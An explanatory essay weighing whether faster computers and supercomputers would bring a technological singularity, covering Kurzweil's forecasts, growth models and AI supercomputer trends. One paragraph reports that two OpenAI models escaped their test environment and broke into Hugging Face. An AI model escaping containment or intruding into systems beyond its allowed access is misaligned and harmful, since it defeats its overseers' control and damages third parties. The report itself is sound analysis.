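# Whether faster computers, supercomputers and quantum computers would bring about a technological singularity

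## What a technological singularity is and how hardware enters the argument

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that people can no longer foresee or control its results. Much of the case for expecting one rests on computers, whose speed has grown enormously over several decades. The argument is that if this growth continues, machines will one day be better than people at inventing things, including better machines. Most people who believed this used to expect the singularity to be decades away, but in 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies said it had begun.

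Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, was the first of them. "We have entered the Singularity", he wrote on 4 January 2026 on X, which he owns. That sentence was the whole post, according to the blogger Pa Rock (2026). On the *Moonshots* podcast the same week, he compared the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which nothing returns, and attributed the exponential growth of AI to better algorithms, chips and data (LaPresse, 2026). By the end of the month he had softened the claim to "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026), but in July he went back to the stronger wording. His forecasts have a poor record. In 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work) by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

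Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast *Relentless*, after the interviewer Ti Morse asked him what drives the heads of technology companies. The episode, Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), came out on 25 July, and Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, places the remark about 16 minutes and 46 seconds in. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman added that AI had moved along an exponential curve on which nobody could single out a tipping point. He had written much the same in June 2025 in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", though Fortune (2025) noted that he did not yet mean fully automated self-improvement.

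The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a regular critic of the AI industry, writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knows, nobody making the claim has defined the term. This is slightly unfair to Musk, who explained the term on *Moonshots*, but his explanation treats irreversibility, exponential growth and machines that surpass human intelligence as one idea, although they are separate ideas with separate histories.

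### Three meanings of the word

The oldest meaning of "singularity" concerns the limits of prediction. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the word in 1983 and argued that once minds greater than ours exist, we cannot predict what they will do, just as a novelist cannot write a convincing character cleverer than any human.

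Vinge also tied the idea to hardware more openly than any other writer. *The coming technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: single computers, large computer networks, very close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and largely for that reason he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) describes the singularity as the scenario in which exponential growth of hardware continues at least long enough to create our successors. This condition is modest in that the growth may stop once those successors exist, but it makes hardware only a precondition and does not explain how a fast enough computer becomes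 intelligent.

The second meaning is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1966) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

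Good's argument does not establish how large the improvements would be, even if each machine can improve on its predecessor. If the first redesign makes a machine 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, the improvements never end, but the machines level off about 21 percent above the starting point. An explosion requires gains that hold steady or grow as the easy improvements run out. Good also does not specify whether the gains come from chips or programs, so an intelligence explosion could take place on hardware that never changes.

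The third meaning, accelerating change, comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. He extrapolates from existing trends in technology, above all the falling price of computation, to predict human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and machines around 2045. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2007 that the various meanings do not support one another. Someone who predicts the 2040s from a smooth curve claims to foresee what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives, which Vinge thought impossible, and leaves out the sudden acceleration that Good expected.

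A technological singularity is different from a "paradigm shift", though commentators sometimes treat them as the same. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made the phrase famous, used it to mean the replacement of one framework of scientific work by another. A field can go through such a change once and then advance at its old speed. When engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, they changed how everyone built computers, but people still designed each new machine and could still forecast the future of computing. A paradigm shift therefore doesn't imply a horizon beyond which forecasts fail, a loop of self-improvement or lasting acceleration. If quantum computers one day replaced ordinary ones for some kinds of calculation, that would be good evidence of a paradigm shift but, by itself, no evidence of a singularity.

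In reply to the 2026 claims about the horizon, Marcus says that people can still switch the systems off. Altman spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their closed environment during a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marcus points out that a person had launched the test and that OpenAI had left out its usual safeguards. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), adds that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set. This bears on control more than on Good's loop, because a machine that designs its successor on human orders would start the loop just as well as one with aims of its own.

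Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, challenge the loop directly in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. They argue that today's models cannot make themselves smarter because their internal parameters stay fixed once training ends. A smarter model requires another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy. This is correct, but it proves less than they suggest, because in Good's scenario one machine builds the next, and no machine has to rewrite itself while it runs. Riemer and Peter also acknowledge that models already help to generate training data and write code. How much of the loop still depends on people matters more. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) fairly summarised the situation in August, when people still chose the research goals, checked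 the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, but pieces of the loop were beginning to fall into place.

That leaves accelerating change, which fits Altman's own description best. But a steady exponential curve has no special point that could mark the arrival of a singularity. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, on Altman's gradual account each new capability could be taken as another sign that the transformation has begun, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against him.

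### Exponential and singular growth

The mathematics makes the difference precise. The philosopher Toby Ord sets it out in a paper on AI that helps to build better AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with an equation that economists often use:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of technological capability, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed.

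Take a capability that starts at 1, with k = 0.1 a year:

| Years elapsed | A when r = 1 | A when r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

The left-hand curve follows A = e^(0.1t), where e is about 2.718, and doubles every 6.9 years forever. The right-hand curve follows A = 1/(1 − 0.1t). Its first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 years and the third 1.25 years. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into exactly ten years. Mathematicians call the end point a singularity, and growth of this kind is called singular growth.

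Whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time depends on r, and small differences in r matter. With the same start and the same k, growth reaches infinity after 20 years if r is 1.5, after 100 years if r is 1.1, and never if r is exactly 1. It is hard to tell an exponent of 1.0 from one of 1.1 in a short run of noisy data, which is a good reason to distrust a singularity predicted from the early part of a curve.

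Ord also shows that growth can overtake every exponential without being singular. His example is dA/dt = A log A, in which the feedback strengthens only in proportion to the logarithm of A. With the same k = 0.1 as in the cases above and a starting value of 2, A reaches 6.6 after ten years, 168 after twenty and about 1.1 million after thirty, while an exponential with the same k and starting value reaches 5.4, 15 and 40. (Starting at 1 would leave A stuck there, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.) The logarithm of A itself grows exponentially, so A eventually overtakes growth at any fixed percentage rate, but it remains finite at every date.

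Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by the current speed. Growth is singular if these times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite total. The total is finite when the speed is A² but infinite when it is A log A, although growth is faster than exponential in both cases. Showing that growth is faster than exponential is therefore not enough to show that it is singular.

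Such models can be useful to people who don't believe in an infinite machine, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in one. Researchers take the point where a model reaches infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must limit growth earlier, as when an exponential turns out to be the lower half of an S-shaped curve. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, concluded from this that self-improving machines would only bring us a little sooner to the same limits on how large and fast computers can be. Whether that rules out a singularity depends on how high the limits are. A limit at three times present capability would make the singularity a non-event, while a limit a million times higher would leave room for most of what Vinge feared.

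### Where hardware stands in the equation

The economist Charles Jones supplied the model that many writers on AI now adapt. In it the growth of technology depends on the amount of research labour, L:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 to allow for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers can produce less than twice as much. The parameter β, which is above zero, measures how much harder ideas get to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

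AI changes this if programs can do the research. Ord, following a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, writes the labour supply as L = CA, where C is the amount of computing hardware devoted to research and A is now the efficiency with which AI software uses it. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the exponent on A exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Ord warns that this describes a labour explosion, with more and more artificial researchers of the same ability, and that nobody has yet modelled growing intelligence in the same way.

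The same assumptions about research can give slower-than-exponential or singular growth, depending on whether hardware, C, grows along with A. With the invented values λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the exponent is 0.2 for a fixed number of human researchers and 0.7 for AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. Growth is slower than exponential in both cases. If hardware instead grows in proportion to A, because better AI brings better or more chips, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is singular. The AI pioneers Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, around 2000, built their models around this kind of feedback, with artificial researchers speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

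Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in operations. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. A supercomputer running at 10^18 FLOP/s does in one second what would take all eight billion people on Earth about four years if each did one sum a second without sleeping.

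Speed alone is a poor measure of progress, because anyone with enough money can build a faster supercomputer out of more of the same chips. Price-performance, the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, corrects for this. A $10,000 chip that performs 10^14 FLOP/s offers 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, and ten thousand such chips offer no more per dollar.

Effective compute includes the contribution of software as well as hardware, and corresponds to the product CA in Ord's equation. If a laboratory doubles its compute and finds an algorithm that needs a third as many operations for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. Without this distinction, people can easily mistake gains from software for gains from hardware.

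### Three questions for any claim about hardware

An argument that faster computers would lead to a singularity has three steps, and each can fail even if the others hold. The first is that hardware improves as its advocates claim, in price-performance as well as in size, and on tasks that matter. This step has more measurements behind it than the others, and enthusiasts tend to focus on it.

Whether the improvement then raises the ability to make discoveries depends, in Jones's terms, on λ and β. A machine a thousand times faster may yield far fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries if ideas are getting scarcer, or if the work depends on experiments that computers can't speed up.

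Another question is whether that ability leads to better or more hardware fast enough to keep growth accelerating. For this to happen, C has to respond to A, through chip designs, factories and power stations. The speed of this response matters as much as its size. Ord shows that growth cannot be singular unless the generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes, rapidly approaches zero.

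## Kurzweil's forecast from the falling price of computation

The best-known date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a forecast of how cheap computation will become. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* uses the book to reconstruct the short calculation behind that number.

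### How he arrived at 2045

Kurzweil measured price-performance as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. He expected this to reach 10^17 in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. He also expected the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computation by 2030, which is a billion times $1,000. He estimated that one human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second and rounded the population up to ten billion, for a combined 10^26 calculations per second.

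| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Lots of $1,000 spent each year | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| New capacity each year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| New capacity as a multiple of humanity's | 1 | 1 billion |

On these figures, the computers built in a single year match the computing capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s. Kurzweil did not call that the singularity, because he thought human capability would not yet have changed profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion times that capacity, and suggests it makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. That seems right, and it makes Kurzweil's forecast more cautious than it sounds.

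The speed of the last stretch is a bigger problem. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about thirteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every five months. Yet Kurzweil wrote that information technology doubles in power about every year, which gives a factor of a billion in thirty years. At that pace $1,000 would not buy 10^26 calculations per second until the 2060s. Part of the gap comes from inconsistent figures. He also expected $1,000 to buy a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030, or 10^19 calculations per second, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the book, puts the 10^26 milestone at 2049 instead. The formula in the appendix still requires the doubling time to shrink, from about fourteen months in 2005 to about eight in 2045, so steady exponential growth would be too slow to meet the date.

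### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) expects growth to speed up because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to biological evolution as well as to technology. Each stage of development produces more capable methods, which help to create the next stage, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. He adds investment as a second source of growth. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money into it, so the rate of growth itself rises.

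His evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. He argues that a new technology takes over whenever the old one nears its limit, so the S-curves join into one continuing exponential. He proposed three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, as the sixth technology.

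This part of the theory offers a reason to think that progress in computing need not end when one kind of chip does. It is weak as a law, because four past transitions between technologies are a small sample, and nothing in the theory guarantees that a successor will be ready on time or improve as fast as the technology it replaces. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil nevertheless thinks the trend makes the singularity inevitable.

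The mathematics in the appendix is simple. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then multiplies the right-hand side of the second equation by N, the resources people devote to computation, and assumes that N also grows exponentially. The result is double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

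The forecast depends mostly on two assumptions. The equations have no term like Jones's β, so they assume that ideas don't get harder to find. Kurzweil calls his version conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects, but that describes how inventions combine and doesn't show that they stay equally easy to make. The growth of N, spending on computation, is also assumed rather than derived. According to the appendix, the world already spends about a trillion dollars a year on computation. The world economy produces a little over a hundred trillion, so that spending cannot rise much more than a hundredfold unless the economy itself grows rapidly.

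Kurzweil considered equations that reach infinity at a finite date, as even dW/dt = W² does, but rejected them. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite, and he thought a double exponential fitted the data better. He instead proposed a growth term of the form W log W, by analogy with the value of a network, which he thought rises faster than the number of its users but more slowly than the square of that number. This is the same form as Ord's example of growth that overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's singularity is therefore not a date when knowledge becomes infinite, and his equation has no special point in 2045. He chose that year by deciding how large a multiple of human intelligence would count as a singularity.

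### What the price of computing has done since

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his two main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger of people and machines. He expects people to connect their brains to computers during the 2030s and to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes earlier statements in which he said the merger would multiply our intelligence a billionfold. He says he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and does not expect rates of change to become infinite.

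The new book reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. Critics who expected the trend to collapse were wrong, but doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have given a factor of 262,000. The actual doubling time was about sixteen months, the figure Kurzweil now uses, so the doublings have become slower since 2001 rather than faster. His new graph shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. In an interview with Science Friday, the American radio programme, he gave that straight line as the reason his forecasts had come out right. He derived his original date from a line that bent upward, and he has kept that date even though the new line does not.

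The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) finds that Kurzweil's own data fall short of his forecast for 2023, when $1,000 should have bought about 10^16 calculations per second, by a factor of about a hundred. It also reports two checks of his wider predictions by volunteers from the online forum LessWrong. Of 172 claims he had made in 1999 about the following ten years, they judged 42 percent true and 46 percent false. Of 105 claims about 2019, they judged 24 percent true and 67 percent false. Kurzweil predicted the direction of change fairly well but its speed poorly, and several of the claims that had failed for 2009 had come true by 2020.

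A chip in use in 2026 also falls far short of Kurzweil's forecast. Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, performs about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on the eight-bit numbers that AI programs often use. When Nvidia announced the Blackwell chips in 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price at $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, a buyer gets about 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^17 for 2026, some 800 times more. The gap would be larger if the comparison included the price of the rest of the machine or used the more precise arithmetic of older computers. It would be smaller if the comparison used the cost of making the chips, because scarce AI chips sell for far more than that.

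How much a shortfall of this size matters depends on the growth rate. The table starts from a round 10^14 for $1,000 in 2026:

| Growth in price-performance | Time for a thousandfold gain | One brain (10^16) for $1,000 | All brains (10^26) for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 10 years | 2033 | 2066 |
| Doubling every 16 months | 13 years | 2035 | 2079 |
| 1.5 times a year | 17 years | 2037 | 2094 |

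Growth of 1.5 times a year would take seventeen years to produce the thousandfold gain that Kurzweil expected in ten. A trillion dollars' worth of chips at the 2026 price would add 10^23 operations per second, a thousandth of his figure for humanity. With constant spending and growth of 1.5 times a year, a year's production would match all human brains around 2043, just before his singularity is due, rather than exceed them a billion times over as he forecast.

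### Moore's law, flattening curves and physical limits

Gordon Moore of Intel put the doubling time in Moore's law at two years in 1975. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that the law would end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. The doubling has slowed rather than stopped, and Intel said in 2015 that its own doubling time had increased to about two and a half years. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could also switch faster without overheating. Since then, the clock speed of ordinary processors has stayed at a few billion cycles per second.

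Graphics processors took over, as Kurzweil had said something would, but they were not a new material and are still mostly flat silicon. They do thousands of simple calculations side by side, which designers found suited neural networks very well. Some of their gains cannot be repeated. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed, as does going to eight bits and then to four, but only two more halvings are possible after that. The gains are also limited to certain kinds of calculation, so a chip that works very well for neural networks may do little for a weather model.

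The physicist Theodore Modis argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that an S-curve fits real growth better. On his reading, once growth reaches the "knee" where Kurzweil expects an explosion, only about another factor of a hundred remains. Kurzweil replies that critics confuse a single technology with the whole succession of them. This is a fair reply for computing, where price-performance has risen by far more than a factor of a hundred since any plausible date for the knee, but it doesn't rule out an S-curve for the succession as a whole. Two decades of slower doubling are consistent with the start of a leveling-off, and also with a steady exponential that seems to have slowed only by comparison with the 1990s, an unusually good decade.

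In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess starts from Kurzweil's remark that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the pace of the year 2000, in the next fourteen years and then the same again in seven. Bess continues the series "and so on", which quickly leads to an absurd result. The intervals of 14, 7, 3.5 years and so forth add up to 28 years, so progress would become infinite in 2028. This misreads Kurzweil's underlying model, though his rounded examples make the mistake easy. In the model, the pace of progress doubles every decade, so successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink too slowly to have a finite total, so progress never becomes infinite.

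Physics limits computing capacity however inventive engineers are. *Epilogue* (2005), the closing chapter of Kurzweil's book, puts the capacity of the universe at about 10^90 calculations per second, which is too high to constrain computing this century. Energy would become a constraint sooner, because erasing a single bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. If each calculation erased only one bit, the 10^35 calculations per second of new capacity in the mid-2040s column would need about 3 × 10^14 watts, more than ten times the power that humanity uses today in all forms. That figure covers only one year's production of computers and assumes they are perfectly efficient, whereas real chips use many thousands of times more energy per operation. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle get below the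 limit, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Physical limits are a strong objection to machines reaching a billion times humanity's intelligence by 2045, but hardly an objection to machines much more capable than one person. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near what physics allows (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*), and a brain runs on about 20 watts.

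### Selected examples

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, doubts that technology as a whole has accelerated. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compares his life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, saw mainly the arrival of computers and the contraceptive pill. The moon landings led to little, and cancer and stroke kept killing people at much the same rate.

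Readers of the article replied that he had chosen his examples too. One had agreed at first, but then tried listing what had changed since about 1957 and produced a very long list, from pacemakers and medical scanners to mobile phones and the internet. Another pointed out that no timeline of inventions can settle the matter without a measure of their importance. Kurzweil's choice of graphs is also selective. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* lists the plots in his second chapter, which cover memory chips, processor speeds, hard drives, genetic databases, internet hosts and nanotechnology citations. Nearly all of these concern storing, moving or processing information, and plots for concrete, aircraft speeds and hip replacements would have looked very different.

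The reader with the long list also thought Nordmann's argument beside the point, because a singularity depends on whether people can muster enough processing power to produce self-improving AI, regardless of progress in cancer treatment. That is a good defence of the calculation in the 2005 book. It works less well for the 2024 version, in which the singularity is a merger of brains and machines and therefore needs neurosurgery and biology to advance as fast as chips. Nordmann had attacked this step. Between 2002 and 2006 the rate at which people could send signals from their brains to a computer rose from 2 bits a minute to 40, and enthusiasts extrapolated that it would match speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the real limits were the intense concentration the method demanded and how little anyone knew about how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, and faster chips do not ease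 either limit.

### Comparing computers with the brain

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 2005 appendix uses a rounder 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and about 10^19 for one that follows every neuron and connection in detail.

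Moravec, the roboticist, had started from the retina, which engineers already knew how to imitate. Computer-vision programs need roughly a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion about as well as a human retina. He scaled this figure up to the whole brain by weight and got about 10^14 instructions per second. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the main methods for making such estimates in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. His estimates from the brain's known mechanisms ran mostly from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

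These figures differ by factors of thousands, but exponential growth limits how much that changes the forecast date. An error by a factor of a hundred shifts the date by about seven years if price-performance doubles every year, and by about eleven if it grows by a factor of 1.5 a year. At the slower rate, Carlsmith's full range spans about 23 years. That is too wide to support a date like 2029, but narrow enough to place the relevant hardware in the first half of this century.

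Supercomputers have passed all of these marks except the 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection. IBM's Roadrunner reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, Japan's K computer 10^16 in 2011 and the American machine Frontier 10^18 in 2022. Kurzweil had expected 10^16 around 2010, so he was nearly right about the hardware. None of these machines became intelligent. They ran the programs people gave them, which simulated weapons, weather and molecules.

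One possible explanation is that counting arithmetic operations leaves out something difficult that brains do. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares communication instead, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. It estimates the brain's performance at between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, up to ten times that of the supercomputers of the time. Brains are further ahead on this measure than on arithmetic, but not by enough to explain why computers lacked any intelligence at all.

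Learning better explains why supercomputers with the brain's estimated speed did not match human abilities. The figures above concern the speed needed to run a brain. A newborn's brain already has that speed, but it needs decades of experience to acquire an adult's abilities. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years. Roadrunner would have needed thirty years of uninterrupted work to do as many, even if somebody had known what program to give it. The training runs of the largest language models reached that total in the early 2020s, at about the time when such models became useful for a wide range of mental work. The match may be partly luck, given how uncertain the brain figure is, but it fits a forecast based on hardware much better than the supercomputers' failure to match human abilities does.

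### Is software the bottleneck?

Kurzweil called fast hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that working models soon followed the data, so scientists would have models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden replied that this confuses collecting biological data with understanding it, and that our understanding grows much more slowly. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never measures the speed of software progress in years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready when the hardware was.

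Chalmers went further in 2010, writing that the history of AI suggested software was the biggest bottleneck, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, so extrapolating from hardware was a poor guide. This was reasonable, since hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

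Others thought that cheap hardware would lead to the necessary software. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) attribute to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge the argument that once processing power on the scale of a human brain is inexpensive, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within about two decades. The argument assumes that cheap computing would help people find algorithms, but in 2010 it was hard to say why it would.

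Large neural networks have since supplied one. A neural network is a program made of many simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken as it trains on examples, so training produces much of what a programmer would once have written by hand. Kurzweil recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell in 1964 and seeing the Perceptron, a single-layer network that recognised printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought more layers would solve the problem but had not tried it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer cannot carry out certain simple logical operations, and most of the funding disappeared. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than anyone had at the time. By Kurzweil's count, the price-performance of computing rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016,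 and in the 2010s these networks began to work.

On this account, Chalmers was wrong about how far away the algorithms were. Researchers already had an important part of what they needed, but they could not tell how good it was because they could not afford fast enough computers. Cheap hardware also sped up the search for better algorithms, since researchers have to test each new idea in trial runs. In 2010 most experts would have dismissed Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, but it no longer looks eccentric.

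His account is a little too neat, though, because faster hardware was not enough. Researchers also needed a practical way to train neural networks with many layers, which became widely known in 1986, and today's language models depend on the transformer, a 2017 network design that processes long passages of text efficiently. A laboratory with the chips of 2026 and the algorithms of 1969 would not have a chatbot. But Chalmers's objection relied on a sharp division between hardware and software, and that division no longer holds, because the benefits of better algorithms now often appear only with large amounts of compute.

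The networks' builders also borrowed only a rough sketch of the neuron, whereas Kurzweil had expected the software to come from models of the brain. The mid-2020s passed without a model of every brain region. Spending mattered as much as the falling price of computation. The compute used for the largest models grew several times faster each year than price-performance did, because companies bought far more chips.

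## AI training supercomputers from Summit to Colossus 2

Most of the compute behind large AI models now comes from AI supercomputers, single sites where tens or hundreds of thousands of chips can train one model. They grew out of the machines that governments built for science. In 2019, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the leading machine for both science and AI. Scientific and AI hardware have since diverged, and comparing their speeds easily leads to mistakes.

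### Why the two kinds of speed do not compare

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, comes out twice a year. It uses a test called LINPACK, in which each machine must solve a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about sixteen digits. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place in June with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. *Colossus 2*, a directory page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the Memphis data centre of that name at 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second. On these figures, Colossus 2 looks a thousand times faster than LineShine.

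The gap would be far smaller if both machines did the same job. The figure for Colossus 2 counts operations on 8-bit numbers, which are accurate to only one or two digits. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does about thirty times as many of these per second as 64-bit operations. The figure also assumes that every chip runs at its theoretical maximum, whereas LineShine's is a measured speed, about 80 percent of its maximum. Training runs usually reach perhaps 40 percent of their chips' maximum.

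Low precision would ruin many scientific programs. A weather model calculates each moment from the one before, so small rounding errors build up over thousands of steps. A neural network in training adjusts billions of connections by tiny, noisy amounts, and errors in individual numbers mostly cancel out, so AI developers give up precision for speed. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compare two machines with similar LINPACK scores, Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku. Eagle, unlike Fugaku, has chips made for AI, and it is almost seven times as fast on 8-bit numbers.

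LineShine is closer to Fugaku. On a separate TOP500 test that allows lower precision, it came fourth, at 3.6 times its 64-bit speed. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine had pushed into second place on the main list, came first, at 9.2 times its 64-bit speed. Experts told Reuters that LineShine's win does not give China the fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

The TOP500 also misses many AI machines, because entry is voluntary and running LINPACK ties up a computer that a company could be using to train models or serve customers. In November TOP500 (2026) announced that only 27 machines on its latest list were new, by far the fewest ever. This need not be worrying, because the list doesn't cover the companies that now buy most of the chips.

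### From Summit to Colossus 2

Pilz and colleagues gathered public information on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and compared them by their speed on 16-bit numbers, a format nearly all of them support. The first four rows below come from their data and the last from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Machine | Year as leader | AI chips | 16-bit FLOP/s | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
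| Summit | 2019 | 28,000 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 13 MW | $0.2 billion |
| Frontier | 2022 | 38,000 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 40 MW | $0.6 billion |
| Meta's training cluster | 2024 | 25,000 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 40 MW | $0.9 billion |
| Colossus | 2025 | 200,000 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| Colossus 2 | 2026 | 440,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |

Summit had 27,648 AI chips, and scientists used it for many kinds of research. Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, built both Colossus machines to train and run commercial models. Companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. Their leading machines became 2.7 times as fast each year, compared with 1.9 times for those of governments and universities. The fastest growth has therefore been in machines that most scientists cannot use freely.

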